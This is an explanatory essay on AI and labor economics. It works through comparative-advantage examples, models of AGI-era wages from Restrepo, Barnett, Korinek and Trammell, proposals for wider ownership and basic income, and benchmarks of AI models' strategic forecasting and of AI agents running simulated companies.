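Suppose an economy produces only reports and care visits. An hour of compute can produce 100 reports or, using robots, 10 visits. An hour of human work can produce one report or one visit. Each visit made by AI therefore means 10 fewer reports, while each visit made by a person means only one fewer, so under comparative advantage people should do the visits.

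Suppose this economy has 1,000 hours of compute and 1,000 hours of human work a day, and its customers want 5,000 visits and as many reports as they can get.

| What people do | Hours of compute on visits | Visits | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Write reports | 500 | 5,000 | 51,000 |
| Make visits | 400 | 5,000 | 60,000 |

When people make visits, the economy's output rises by 10,000 reports, or ten for each hour of human work. An hour's work can earn at most ten reports, because a customer could instead get the visit from a tenth of an hour of compute, which would otherwise make ten reports. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar result for a whole economy, in which wages approach the value of the compute needed to replace the worker.

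People will accept no less than one report for a visit, because they could write one themselves in the same hour. Their pay above that minimum depends on demand. If customers want 5,000 visits, AI has to make some of them, so people can earn the full ten reports that AI could have written instead of making a visit. If customers want only 500 visits, half of the available human hours are enough. People without visits to make can write only one report an hour, so they offer to make visits for slightly more than that, and competition drives everyone's pay down to about one report. The comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but when demand is high, people earn about ten times as much per visit and do twice as much paid visiting work.

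Changes in technology can also move the maximum wage. The next table starts with compute at $100 an hour. Its last column shows how long someone earning the maximum wage would have to work to pay $200 a week for a room if the price of land, and so the rent, stayed the same.

| | Price of a report | Maximum hourly pay | Reports an hour's pay buys | Hours of work to rent a room for a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
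| Starting point | $1 | $10 | 10 | 20 |
| Compute becomes ten times cheaper | $0.10 | $1 | 10 | 200 |
| AI becomes ten times better at visits | $1 | $1 | 1 | 200 |
| AI becomes ten times better at reports | $0.10 | $10 | 100 | 20 |

When compute becomes ten times cheaper, an AI visit costs $1 instead of $10, so a person can charge at most $1 for the same visit. An hour's pay still buys ten reports, because reports are also ten times cheaper. But it buys only a tenth as much land, so even someone who worked all 168 hours of the week could not rent the room on wages alone.

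Hendrickson's example also leaves out competition for land. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty should grow bananas, even after Adam becomes ten times better at growing both. But if she has to rent a field and Adam can now outbid her for it, she may be much worse off.

If AI becomes ten times better at visits, an hour of compute produces either 100 reports or 100 visits. A person's hourly pay falls from ten reports to one, which they could have made without trading with anyone. People and AI now both give up one report for each visit, so neither gains from specializing. If AI instead becomes ten times better at reports, an hour's pay buys 100 of them. As in Ide and Talamàs's model, people don't lose when AI improves at what it already does best, but they can lose when it improves at their own kind of work.

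In larger models too, comparative advantage determines who does which work but not what the work pays. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence*, ten of every eleven workers are good at producing things and the other is good at coordinating a team. AI becomes steadily more productive but no better at coordination. The coordinators move into teams of AI systems, where they are most useful, and the productive workers lose their jobs. Everyone ends up where comparative advantage would put them, yet the wages of both groups fall. Under other assumptions, a person in the same model can earn more than an AI that is far better at every kind of production, if coordination is valuable enough.

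The principle therefore determines who should do which work, but not how much the work pays, how many people it employs or who gets the gains. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) points out that anyone willing to work for nothing can have a job, and puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years at about one in three.

### Copying AI

Many critics of Smith's argument reply that the supply of AI can grow much faster than the supply of workers. Copying a program takes minutes, while raising and educating a worker takes about 20 years.

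Ricardo's result depends on capital and workers mostly staying in their own country. If they moved freely, he wrote, it would be better for English investors to make both wine and cloth in Portugal. He thought attachment to home and distrust of foreign governments kept them from doing so. No such attachment stops an investor from putting money into data centers instead of businesses that employ people.

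Each copy of an AI system needs a chip to run on, so copying doesn't eliminate opportunity cost. But as long as renting out compute earns more than it costs to build and run, companies will build more, and its price will fall toward that cost. In the reports-and-visits example, as compute gets cheaper, people keep their comparative advantage in visits, but their pay buys less and less of anything that machines don't make.

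Defenders of Smith's view answer that compute will stay expensive. Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A May 2026 article on the economics website Econlib argues that chips are approaching physical limits. It estimates that shrinking today's chip components to the width of a carbon atom would improve them only about 140-fold. But it also reports that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Chip components shrank only slightly in that time, so most of the drop must have come from smaller models and better software, which aren't limited by the size of atoms.

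Even a fixed stock of chips may not stay valuable. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which machines make some goods almost for free while other resources stay scarce. In this model, compute earns a lasting premium only while the amount of work it can do limits production. If software improves enough for the existing chips to do all the work customers want, the premium disappears.

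### Horses

For much of the nineteenth century, machines made horses more useful. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled them to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Trucks and tractors then spread, and the number fell to about 3 million by 1960.

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but they were replaced because pulling no longer paid for their upkeep. If a horse costs $2 a day to feed, stable and look after, and a truck does the same hauling for $1, the owner will sell the horse, even if hauling is still what it does best. Smith thinks horses were replaced mainly because city land for stables and people's time to care for the animals had more profitable uses. He doesn't think feed was the main problem, since food was becoming cheaper.

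Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can learn new jobs, buy shares in the companies that make the machines and vote to tax the machines' owners. Some customers will also prefer a human provider even when a machine is cheaper. But learning a new job helps only if some job still pays enough to live on. If none does, shares and votes could still keep people comfortable, and their income would then come from ownership and politics instead of comparative advantage.

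### The cost of hiring a person

In Ricardo's example, trading costs nothing and workers can change jobs immediately. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that these simplifications will fail badly once AI is very capable. For many jobs, an AI system could finish the work in less time than a customer would need just to explain it to a person, and the customer would also have to find the right person and agree on a price.

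Suppose that finding a visitor and explaining what a patient needs costs the customer as much as two reports. In the original reports-and-visits example, this lowers the most a person can earn from ten reports to eight. If AI has become ten times better at visits, the most a person can earn before this cost is one report, so the customer would not gain from hiring a human visitor at any wage above zero.

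Using AI has similar costs. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI only if the compute, including failed attempts, plus human review of the result costs less than having a person do the task. If someone must spend 12 minutes checking each AI visit, the customer pays for ten reports' worth of compute plus a fifth of an hour of human work. A person can then earn up to 12.5 reports an hour, because a fifth of that wage, 2.5 reports, is added to the price of the AI visit. The need for supervision therefore raises what people can earn, but they lose that gain as AI becomes reliable.

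Poor work can cost more than it saves. Suppose an AI driver costs $20 a day, and a human driver causes $15 a day more in accidents. A delivery company will hire the human only for less than $5 a day. If the extra accidents cost $25 a day, the company wouldn't let the human drive even for free. As one reader replied to the critique, Smith's position implies that the best AI will be too expensive to use for driving, because its owners can earn more with it elsewhere. That protects the human driver's job only if compute is scarce enough to keep the price of the AI driver above the cost of the human's extra accidents.

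Changing jobs also takes time, and comparative advantage can change direction. If AI became a hundred times better at visits, an hour of compute could produce 100 reports or 1,000 visits. Each report AI wrote would then take the place of 10 visits, while each report a person wrote would take the place of only one, so people should switch from visits to reports. People who made visits would need to retrain just as their old skills lost most of their value. Smith himself worries about such reversals, and imagines medicine becoming a job for AI and then, ten years later, a job for people again, after the medical schools have withered.

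### Competing for land and energy

Smith's argument works because AI needs compute and people don't, but both need energy and land. If the owners of AI can turn more electricity into more compute, and that compute earns more than people can pay for heating or food, the owners will outbid people for those resources. As precedents, Smith notes that farm businesses take most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

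First, Smith argues that turning energy into compute is hard and expensive because it also takes chip factories, and money spent on those doesn't directly take food or fuel away from anyone. Second, he expects governments to tax AI's owners or restrict their use of resources before people starve, and in 2026 he called for laws to stop data centers from taking too much land and energy. According to the critique of Smith, this second answer is about politics, so it no longer shows that economics guarantees people a living.

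The objection is fair, and it applies well before anyone starves. In the reports-and-visits example, the worker could not afford a room even at a fixed price of land, and would be worse off if data centers bid that price up. The effect on people then depends on who owns the land. A care worker who owns a house might gain from rising land prices, while one who rents would not. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a model that leaves out ownership can describe what people buy but not who collects the income from scarce resources.

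### When the better worker loses the step

Hendrickson's rule assigns each task separately, as if its cost didn't depend on who does the tasks before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* drops that assumption and finds that AI can end up doing a step that a person does better. A worker has to check the result when AI does a single step, but when AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one. Giving a middle step to a person breaks the chain and adds work for people on either side of the break.

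The paper gives an example with three steps. For an analyst reporting on why a company's sales have dropped, these could be gathering the data, judging what caused the drop and writing the report. The paper's figures, treated here as minutes, are as follows.

| Step | Doing it by hand | Checking the AI's result once | Chance that the AI gets it right | Average time with AI, including retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
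| Gather the data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Judge the cause | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Write the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each task is considered separately, the analyst should gather the data and judge the cause, and the AI should write the report. That takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes.

If the AI does all three steps and the analyst checks only the finished report, each check takes 4 minutes. The AI gets everything right in 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26 percent, of attempts, so it needs about 3.9 attempts on average, and the analyst spends 15.6 minutes checking. The AI still judges the cause, even though the analyst is almost twice as fast at it, because stopping for human judgment would mean spending 25 minutes on the data as well. In the model, the analyst never gets the judgment back as AI becomes more reliable at any of the three steps.

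The order of steps can determine whether a firm uses AI. Suppose two steps each take 8 minutes by hand and 8.6 minutes with AI. If other human work separates them, people do both in 16 minutes. If they are next to each other, the AI does both and a worker checks once, which takes 12.2 minutes. Reorganizing work can therefore move tasks from people to AI even if the AI does not improve.

This is a different sense of comparative advantage from Ricardo's. The model counts only human time and treats running the AI as free, so it leaves out other uses for the compute. If four attempts at a report used a lot of expensive compute, the analyst might keep making the judgment. The model also assumes that the analyst always recognizes a wrong report. In this example about three out of four reports are wrong, and a mistaken explanation for falling sales can look as convincing as the correct one. Chains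 should therefore spread fastest where a quick look at the final result is enough to catch an error, and more slowly in strategy, where errors are often harder to spot.

Some evidence suggests that firms already work this way. The paper combines ratings of which tasks AI can do with records of how people use Anthropic's models. It orders the tasks using documented business processes and a language model's reconstruction of each occupation's workflow. Tasks done with AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of task in workflows where it does the neighboring tasks. These are correlations, so neighboring tasks may just resemble each other in ways the ratings miss, though comparing similar tasks across workflows makes that less likely.

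## Wages and ownership when machines can do all the work

Comparative advantage does not determine how much people earn, so economists have modeled the extreme case in which AI and robots can do every kind of work. If machines eventually become good at strategy and care, the abundance scenario depends on people earning good pay even in this case.

### Work that growth needs

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo makes two assumptions. The first is that for every kind of work, someone discovers how to do it with a finite amount of compute. He calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Automating a task is then possible but not always worthwhile, because one task might take a second on a single chip and another a week in a full data center. The second is that the stock of compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

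He then divides work into two types. Work is *bottleneck* work if the economy's output can't grow without limit unless either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include food, energy, science, logistics and decision-making, while his examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts, literature and the work of judges. He offers these only as illustrations, because the dividing line depends on what people will want in the future.

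Suppose machines bake bread and 1,000 people deliver it. A robot could make an hour's worth of deliveries, using compute that could otherwise bake 50 loaves. At first an hour of deliveries is worth ten loaves, so people do all of them. As compute grows, bread piles up at the bakeries and deliveries become more valuable. Once an hour of deliveries is worth more than 50 loaves, owners of compute gain by moving some of it from baking to deliveries. Machines then deliver alongside people, and an hour of deliveries stays worth 50 loaves.

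Machines therefore do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. Ricardo's principle doesn't require both sides to specialize completely. If one side is much larger, it makes some of everything, as AI did in the reports-and-visits example when customers wanted more visits than people could make.

Pottery might be supplementary. If there are so many potters that an hour of their work sells for 20 loaves, and replacing that hour with a machine would take 50 loaves' worth of compute, nobody automates pottery. The potter keeps the job but earns less than the courier. In this model, machines leave work entirely to people only when it pays too little to be worth automating.

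### Pay measured in compute

Once machines do all bottleneck work, and if all work is of that type, Restrepo's formula for total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, more machines made people more productive. In this formula, people's work is simply added to the machines' work. A worker earns *A* times the compute it would take to replace them at the task where replacing them is most expensive.

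The labor share is *H* divided by *Q* + *H*, which tends to zero as compute grows. The 1,000 couriers together earn 50,000 loaves an hour whether the economy produces 200,000 loaves' worth an hour or 50 million, but their share of income falls from a quarter to a thousandth.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. All the world's computers can manage about 10²¹, and in the very long run the total could reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply a negligible share of computing power.

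Human brains still account for a substantial share of total computing power. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek estimate that with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, it would match 8 billion brains in about 8 years on the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, and in about 16 years on the highest. Only then would the formula put the labor share at one-half. Software might also need much less computation than a brain does, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, and then workers would be worth less.

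Pay can be high and keep rising even when labor's share of income is tiny. In the simplest version of the model, wages level off while output keeps growing. In another version, AI does science and makes everything more productive, and Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise with technology. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and technology by 10 percent, wages rise by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent, so workers get much richer even as their share of income shrinks.

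### A zone without AI

Under Restrepo's assumptions, average pay can't fall below its level before AGI. If workers earned $50,000 on average before AGI and $40,000 after, a representative group of 100 could move to a zone without AI and work in the old way. The zone would produce $5 million, while the rest of the economy would lose $4 million of output. In a competitive economy, someone would take advantage of that $1 million gain, so average pay must be at least $50,000.

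The guarantee applies only to average pay. A programmer's pay could fall by half if a roofer's rose enough to make up for it. The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and it fails if the zone and the AI economy both need the same land or energy.

Suppose a tenant farmer grows 100 sacks of grain a year by the old methods, keeps 60 and pays 40 in rent. A company with farm robots then offers the landowner 90 sacks. The farmer would have to match that to stay, and would keep only 10. If a data center operator offers 150, the farmer can't stay.

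Restrepo acknowledges this problem and gives two reasons why the damage is limited. AGI would help expand the supply of energy and other scarce inputs, and total income from everything except compute, meaning wages and rents together, would still rise. In the farm example, the landowner gains at least as much as the tenant farmer loses. Restrepo finds this reassuring because people collectively own the land as well as their labor. But the tenant owns only labor, so the guarantee covers people's combined income, not the income of those who have only their work to sell.

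### Two paths to full automation

How workers experience the change depends on whether compute or knowledge runs short first. For example, accountants might keep books, prepare tax returns and negotiate with the tax office, with each task taking more compute to automate than the one before.

If the methods exist but compute is scarce, firms start by automating bookkeeping once compute is cheap enough. Accountants' pay falls for a while as they move into their other two tasks, then recovers. Firms automate negotiating last, and only when accountants already earn what the compute would cost, so their pay doesn't suddenly drop. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

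If compute is plentiful but the methods are missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, and the jobs in that task vanish at once. Accountants may earn a large premium in the meantime, because negotiating has become the only task delaying everyone else's work. They lose that premium as soon as AI learns to negotiate. Restrepo expects the real path to mix this case with one in which compute is scarce.

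If AI could do everything except strategy and care because the methods for those were still missing, the result could look just like the abundance scenario for years. People in those jobs might earn a great deal, but their high pay would be a sign only that AI couldn't yet do the work, not of how long that would last.

### Wages below subsistence

In an essay published in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in the supply of workers. Each extra worker adds less to output if equipment and land don't grow as fast. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of income, equipment 30 percent and land 10 percent, and AGI multiplies the supply of labor by 100. In the standard formula he uses, wages fall by 84 percent if nothing else changes. If equipment also grows a hundredfold, they fall by 37 percent, because land hasn't grown. A 58 percent improvement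 in technology would then return wages to their original level.

Barnett thinks equipment might lag behind computing capacity in the short term, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. But AGI would also speed up construction and invention, so he considers it plausible that wages will hold steady or rise for many years.

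He is more pessimistic about the long run because he thinks invention has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, adding more machines to the same land pushes wages down.

When only people work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labor becomes scarce again. Machines have no such floor, since they need only energy and upkeep. A person's food contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, which as electricity would cost 23 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a machine could do a person's work on the same energy, and its hardware were cheap enough, it could undercut anyone who has to buy food and pay rent.

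Barnett puts the odds of wages falling below subsistence at 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. Both figures are personal estimates, not the output of a model. He believes the limits to invention are still far away, so the 20-year figure must rest mainly on equipment lagging behind, which he regards as uncertain. His estimates concern wages and don't imply that people would go hungry, since they could live on dividends, public benefits or charity.

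### Automation against investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens when investment in machines lags behind automation. As firms automate more tasks, they spread their machines over more work and crowd people into fewer tasks. If automation outpaces investment by enough, firms run out of machines and use people again for tasks that machines can do. Pay then falls to what a machine would earn for the same work.

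Their economy starts with 61 percent of tasks automated, a labor share of 66 percent, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. With these values and the starting wage set at 100, their formula gives the following wages.

| Share of tasks automated | Same stock of machines | Twice as many machines | Ten times as many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 209 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 317 |
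| 80% | 44 | 119 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 468 |
| 95% | 36 | 36 | 182 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

With enough machines, automating most tasks makes workers several times richer, but automating the last few erases the entire gain. The floor of 36 is the least reliable number in the table. Trammell and Korinek point out that we can't tell from today's data what people would earn after full automation, because models that fit the data equally well imply different answers.

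Korinek and Suh simulate four paths.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
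| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. In the last scenario, wages recover because investment catches up while people still have tasks that machines can't do.

If some tasks always remain for people, fast automation can raise wages. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, long-run wage growth is twice the rate at which firms automate the remaining tasks, up to a rate of 9 percent a year. Above that, investment can't keep up with automation and wage growth slows. Above 18 percent, wages collapse.

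Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce and that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After about 25 years, people are no longer scarcer than machines, even though some tasks still require people. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' actual share of income below 5 percent and find no clear rise, so the effect on wages would probably be weaker and come later.

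### Perfect and imperfect substitutes

These models differ mainly in how completely machines can replace people. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once firms have invested in equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ even slightly, existing workers as a group gain from trading with them, though workers in some occupations lose.

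| | Machines replace people perfectly | Machines replace people well but not perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| No scarce natural resources | Wages stagnate | Wages rise rapidly |
| Scarce natural resources | Wages fall toward zero | Wages may rise or fall |

This table assumes that new technology improves machines and does nothing for workers directly. The labor share tends to zero in all four cases.

How imperfect the substitution has to be depends on the share of income that goes to natural resources. If that share is 5 percent, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that wages keep rising as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. Butter and margarine had an elasticity of about 3 in the earlier bakery example, so a small lasting difference between human and machine work could be enough to keep pay growing.

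This is the strongest economic argument for the abundance scenario if machines become very capable. Restrepo would reply that no such difference lasts, because enough compute can make up for anything a machine lacks, and he applies this even to therapists. If he is right, the cost of that compute caps what people can charge, unless buyers insist on a person at any price.

Wages can fall even without scarce resources if robots draw investment away from the tools that people use. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy where people work, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that technology for workers has to improve more than half as fast as robots do to prevent a fall in wages. For example, if robots become 10 percent more efficient each year, technology for workers has to improve by more than 5 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that little can be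 said today about which way wages will go in the end.

### Teams of AI

AI could also displace people without becoming better than them at any task. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence*, six coders and six writers each score 9 at their own skill and 1 at the other. A team's competence depends on both skills, and the weaker one holds it back. A lone coder's competence is 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers reaches 5.

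Bigger teams can divide work more finely, but their members lose more time keeping one another informed. A coordination score measures how well a team copes with this. At the specialists' score of 0.75, the best size is six people, who produce 13.8 units each.

Suppose each copy of an AI system scores 4 at both skills. A team of copies then has a competence of 4, which is lower than the mixed human team's. With a coordination score of 0.80, the best AI team has about eight copies and produces 12.2 units per copy. With a coordination score of 0.90, it has about 17 copies and produces 15.6 units per copy. If a copy costs as much as the lowest wage people will accept, the human teams go out of business when the coordination score passes about 0.85. The number of specialists with jobs then drops from twelve to zero, although the AI has not improved at coding or writing.

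Above a score of 1, a larger team always produces more per copy, so a single giant AI firm tends to take over any very large market. This affects the ceiling on pay in Restrepo's model because, if AI teams need less compute per unit of output as they grow, the cost of replacing a worker can fall without any progress on the worker's own tasks.

The example is also relevant to the abundance scenario because coordinating other people is a large part of managers' work. It includes two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but good at helping others work together. When AI becomes superhuman at coding and writing but not at coordination, pay falls for both coordinators and specialists, as in the simulation with ten producers to each coordinator. But the coordinators go from earning a little over half as much as the specialists to earning more than they do. When AI becomes good enough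 at coordination, some coordinators lose their jobs, while the specialists keep working in a small market that can't support a giant firm.

AI teams are still well short of that point. *Organizing Intelligence* cites estimates implying that ten times as many AI agents produce only three to five times as much, though the estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts. If the theory is right, tests of individual AI systems could miss the improvement that matters most for jobs.

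### Who owns the machines and the land

In all these models, output is enormous and most of it goes to the owners of machines and land. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects chips and robots to get cheaper, but housing, energy and food could become more expensive relative to wages.

Suppose someone earns $40,000 a year and spends $15,000 on rent and $25,000 on everything else. Machines cut the cost of everything else to $5,000, but companies that want land for data centers and robot factories push the rent up to $38,000. The same life now costs $43,000, which is $3,000 more than the person earns. A neighbor on the same pay who owns a home outright needs only $5,000.

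Ownership could also become more concentrated. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* quotes an essay in which Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that a natural limit on inequality will disappear. In the past, when the rich accumulated more hammers, workers to use them became scarcer, so wages rose and the return on hammers fell. If machines can use the hammers, the return stays high, and nearly everything would eventually belong to the families who were richest at the start and saved the most. Trammell and Patel consider a steeply progressive global tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

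Ben Thompson of Stratechery doubts that unequal wealth would matter much. He argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have every material thing they want, and only envy would remain. He is right that unequal wealth need not mean poverty. Suppose two families each own $1 million of shares that return 10 percent a year. One spends 2 percent of its wealth each year and the other 6 percent. After 50 years the first has about $47 million and the second about $7 million, which is far less but still makes it rich. But a family that started with no shares and lost its wages has nothing. Thompson's argument also doesn't cover land, since robots can't make more of it.

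#### Wider ownership

One remedy is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake early. A government could put shares in a broad range of companies into an account for each citizen. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, mentions universal basic capital alongside universal basic income as a way to provide income that doesn't depend on work.

The government could let people spend the dividends but not sell the shares, much as many pension plans restrict withdrawals. Otherwise, people who are short of money might sell their shares, probably to those who already own the most. Shares cost more once investors expect AI to replace most work, so the plan is cheaper the earlier it starts.

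#### Cash transfers

A basic income needs no accounts or shares, and it becomes easier to afford as output grows. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion and pays $60 billion in wages. Machines then raise output to $1 trillion, and wages fall to $30 billion. Replacing the lost wages would take 3 percent of the new output. Korinek calls this transfer a "small sliver". The share is larger when growth is slower. For example, in the extreme 2030 scenario by Korinek and colleagues, compensating office workers takes about 9 percent of GDP.

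The main worry is political. Workers can threaten to strike today because, as Restrepo puts it, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse". With AGI it wouldn't, so people living on transfers would depend on the goodwill of those who pay for them. But pensioners can't threaten to strike either, and rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, partly because they vote. A basic income might be safe for the same reason, as long as elections still decide who governs.

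#### Public claims on compute

Restrepo also suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land or minerals, and sharing out the income from it. Alaska already does this with oil, investing part of its revenue in a fund that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

Unlike oil deposits, data centers have to be built, so if governments claimed too much of the income from compute, companies would build fewer of them or build them elsewhere. A government could avoid this by buying shares at the market price, as Norway's oil fund does around the world, because investors would earn as much as before. It could also tax land, which nobody can move abroad or produce less of.

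A country needs money to buy a stake, and it can tax compute only if it has data centers within its borders. Many poor countries have little money and few data centers, and Korinek considers the distribution of income between countries the most severe part of the problem. If a country's workers lost their value to the world economy, the country might own almost nothing of value to the AI economy except its land and minerals.

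## Strategy and judgment

How long people can live on wages, and not only on what they own, depends partly on how good machines become at strategy. Strategic work is hard to specify and slow to check, which makes it hard to automate and to test. It is easier to examine in parts. Suppose a bakery owner is deciding whether to open a second shop.

| Part of the decision | In the bakery | What the owner might have that AI lacks |
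|---|---|---|
| Producing options | Open in the next town, supply supermarkets, or do neither | Ability, if she thinks of something better |
| Predicting results | How many loaves a second shop would sell | Ability, and information nobody has written down, such as the head baker's plan to quit |
| Choosing among goals | More profit or free weekends | Authority, because it is her business and her weekend |
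| Committing resources | Signing the lease and persuading staff to move | Authority and unwritten information |
| Answering for the outcome | Repaying the bank if the shop fails | Authority, because the law holds her to the debt |

Authority here means that other people accept her decisions and hold her responsible for them. It can last as long as people want a person to have it, however good AI becomes. An advantage in ability ends when AI gets better at the task, and an advantage in information ends when someone tells the AI about the head baker or lets it listen to staff meetings.

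### Producing options and predicting results

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which drew on a startup accelerator and a startup competition, found that language models produced and evaluated strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. One model's ratings of startup pitches correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capitalists. This correlation measures agreement with expert judges, who may be wrong.

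Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, compared predictions with outcomes for 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers posted everyone's predictions before the campaigns closed, so no model could have memorized the results.

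About 20 models read anonymous 500-word summaries of 30 projects and picked the more likely winner from every possible pair. Another 346 people, all managers, made the same kind of choice for three pairs each, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without AI or the internet.

| | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by their top five picks, as a share of the true top five |
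|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The gap between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance. The top score among 20 models also partly reflects luck, though several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. An investor would care most about the last column, because a few projects raised most of the money. In that column, the managers did about as well as the best models. But one project raised about 41 percent of the top five's money, so the results there depend heavily on who spotted it.

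Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's made the forecast worse, lowering the correlation to 0.67. But the test was short and simple, since campaigns last a few weeks and no rival responds to the forecast. It also measured fundraising, which is not the same as building a successful company. The managers were online volunteers earning $7.50 and a chance of a bonus, not executives risking their own budgets.

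Forecasting contests use a stronger human baseline, "superforecasters", who have a long record of unusually accurate predictions. These contests usually report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports older results from the benchmark ForecastBench, on which superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and leading 2024 models between 0.122 and 0.136. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews studies from 2025 in which newer models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Those studies don't cover the models of late 2026.

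Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models search the web and then forecast all 104 matches before they were played. None predicted better than the betting market, but few people can, so this isn't evidence of a human advantage. All four models picked the same result as most likely in 92 percent of matches, which is the more useful finding for strategy.

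If every bakery in town asks similar AI systems the same question, they will get much the same advice. Csaszar and colleagues therefore expect companies to compete less on forecasts and more on private data, how they frame problems and how fast they act. For example, an owner who knows that her head baker is about to quit has information that her rivals' systems lack.

### Running a company for 500 days

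Strategy also means repeatedly committing money as conditions change. In the *CEO-Bench* simulation (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an AI agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are, so it has to work that out from cancellations and social media posts.

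Sixteen models played three times each, and only three of the models ever finished with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million in its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, and four models went bankrupt every time.

A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules made $15.8 million, more than any model. The comparison is unfair to the models because the researchers tried many versions of the program and kept the best, while each model had to work out the market as it went. The results show that models from mid-2026 were erratic over long periods, though their developers have released stronger ones since. No people played, so the results don't show that a human chief executive would do better.

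*CEO Arena* (2026) had eight AI chief executives compete in one market for 500 simulated days. Most lost money on average, and when one company gained, the market as a whole sometimes lost. This study, too, compared the AI executives with a reference policy, not with people.

Two other studies involved people, with opposite results. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise in which players balance current profits against investment in a new technology. Csaszar and colleagues report that the models outperformed human decision-makers. But business schools use the exercise widely, so the models' training data may have included advice on how to win it.

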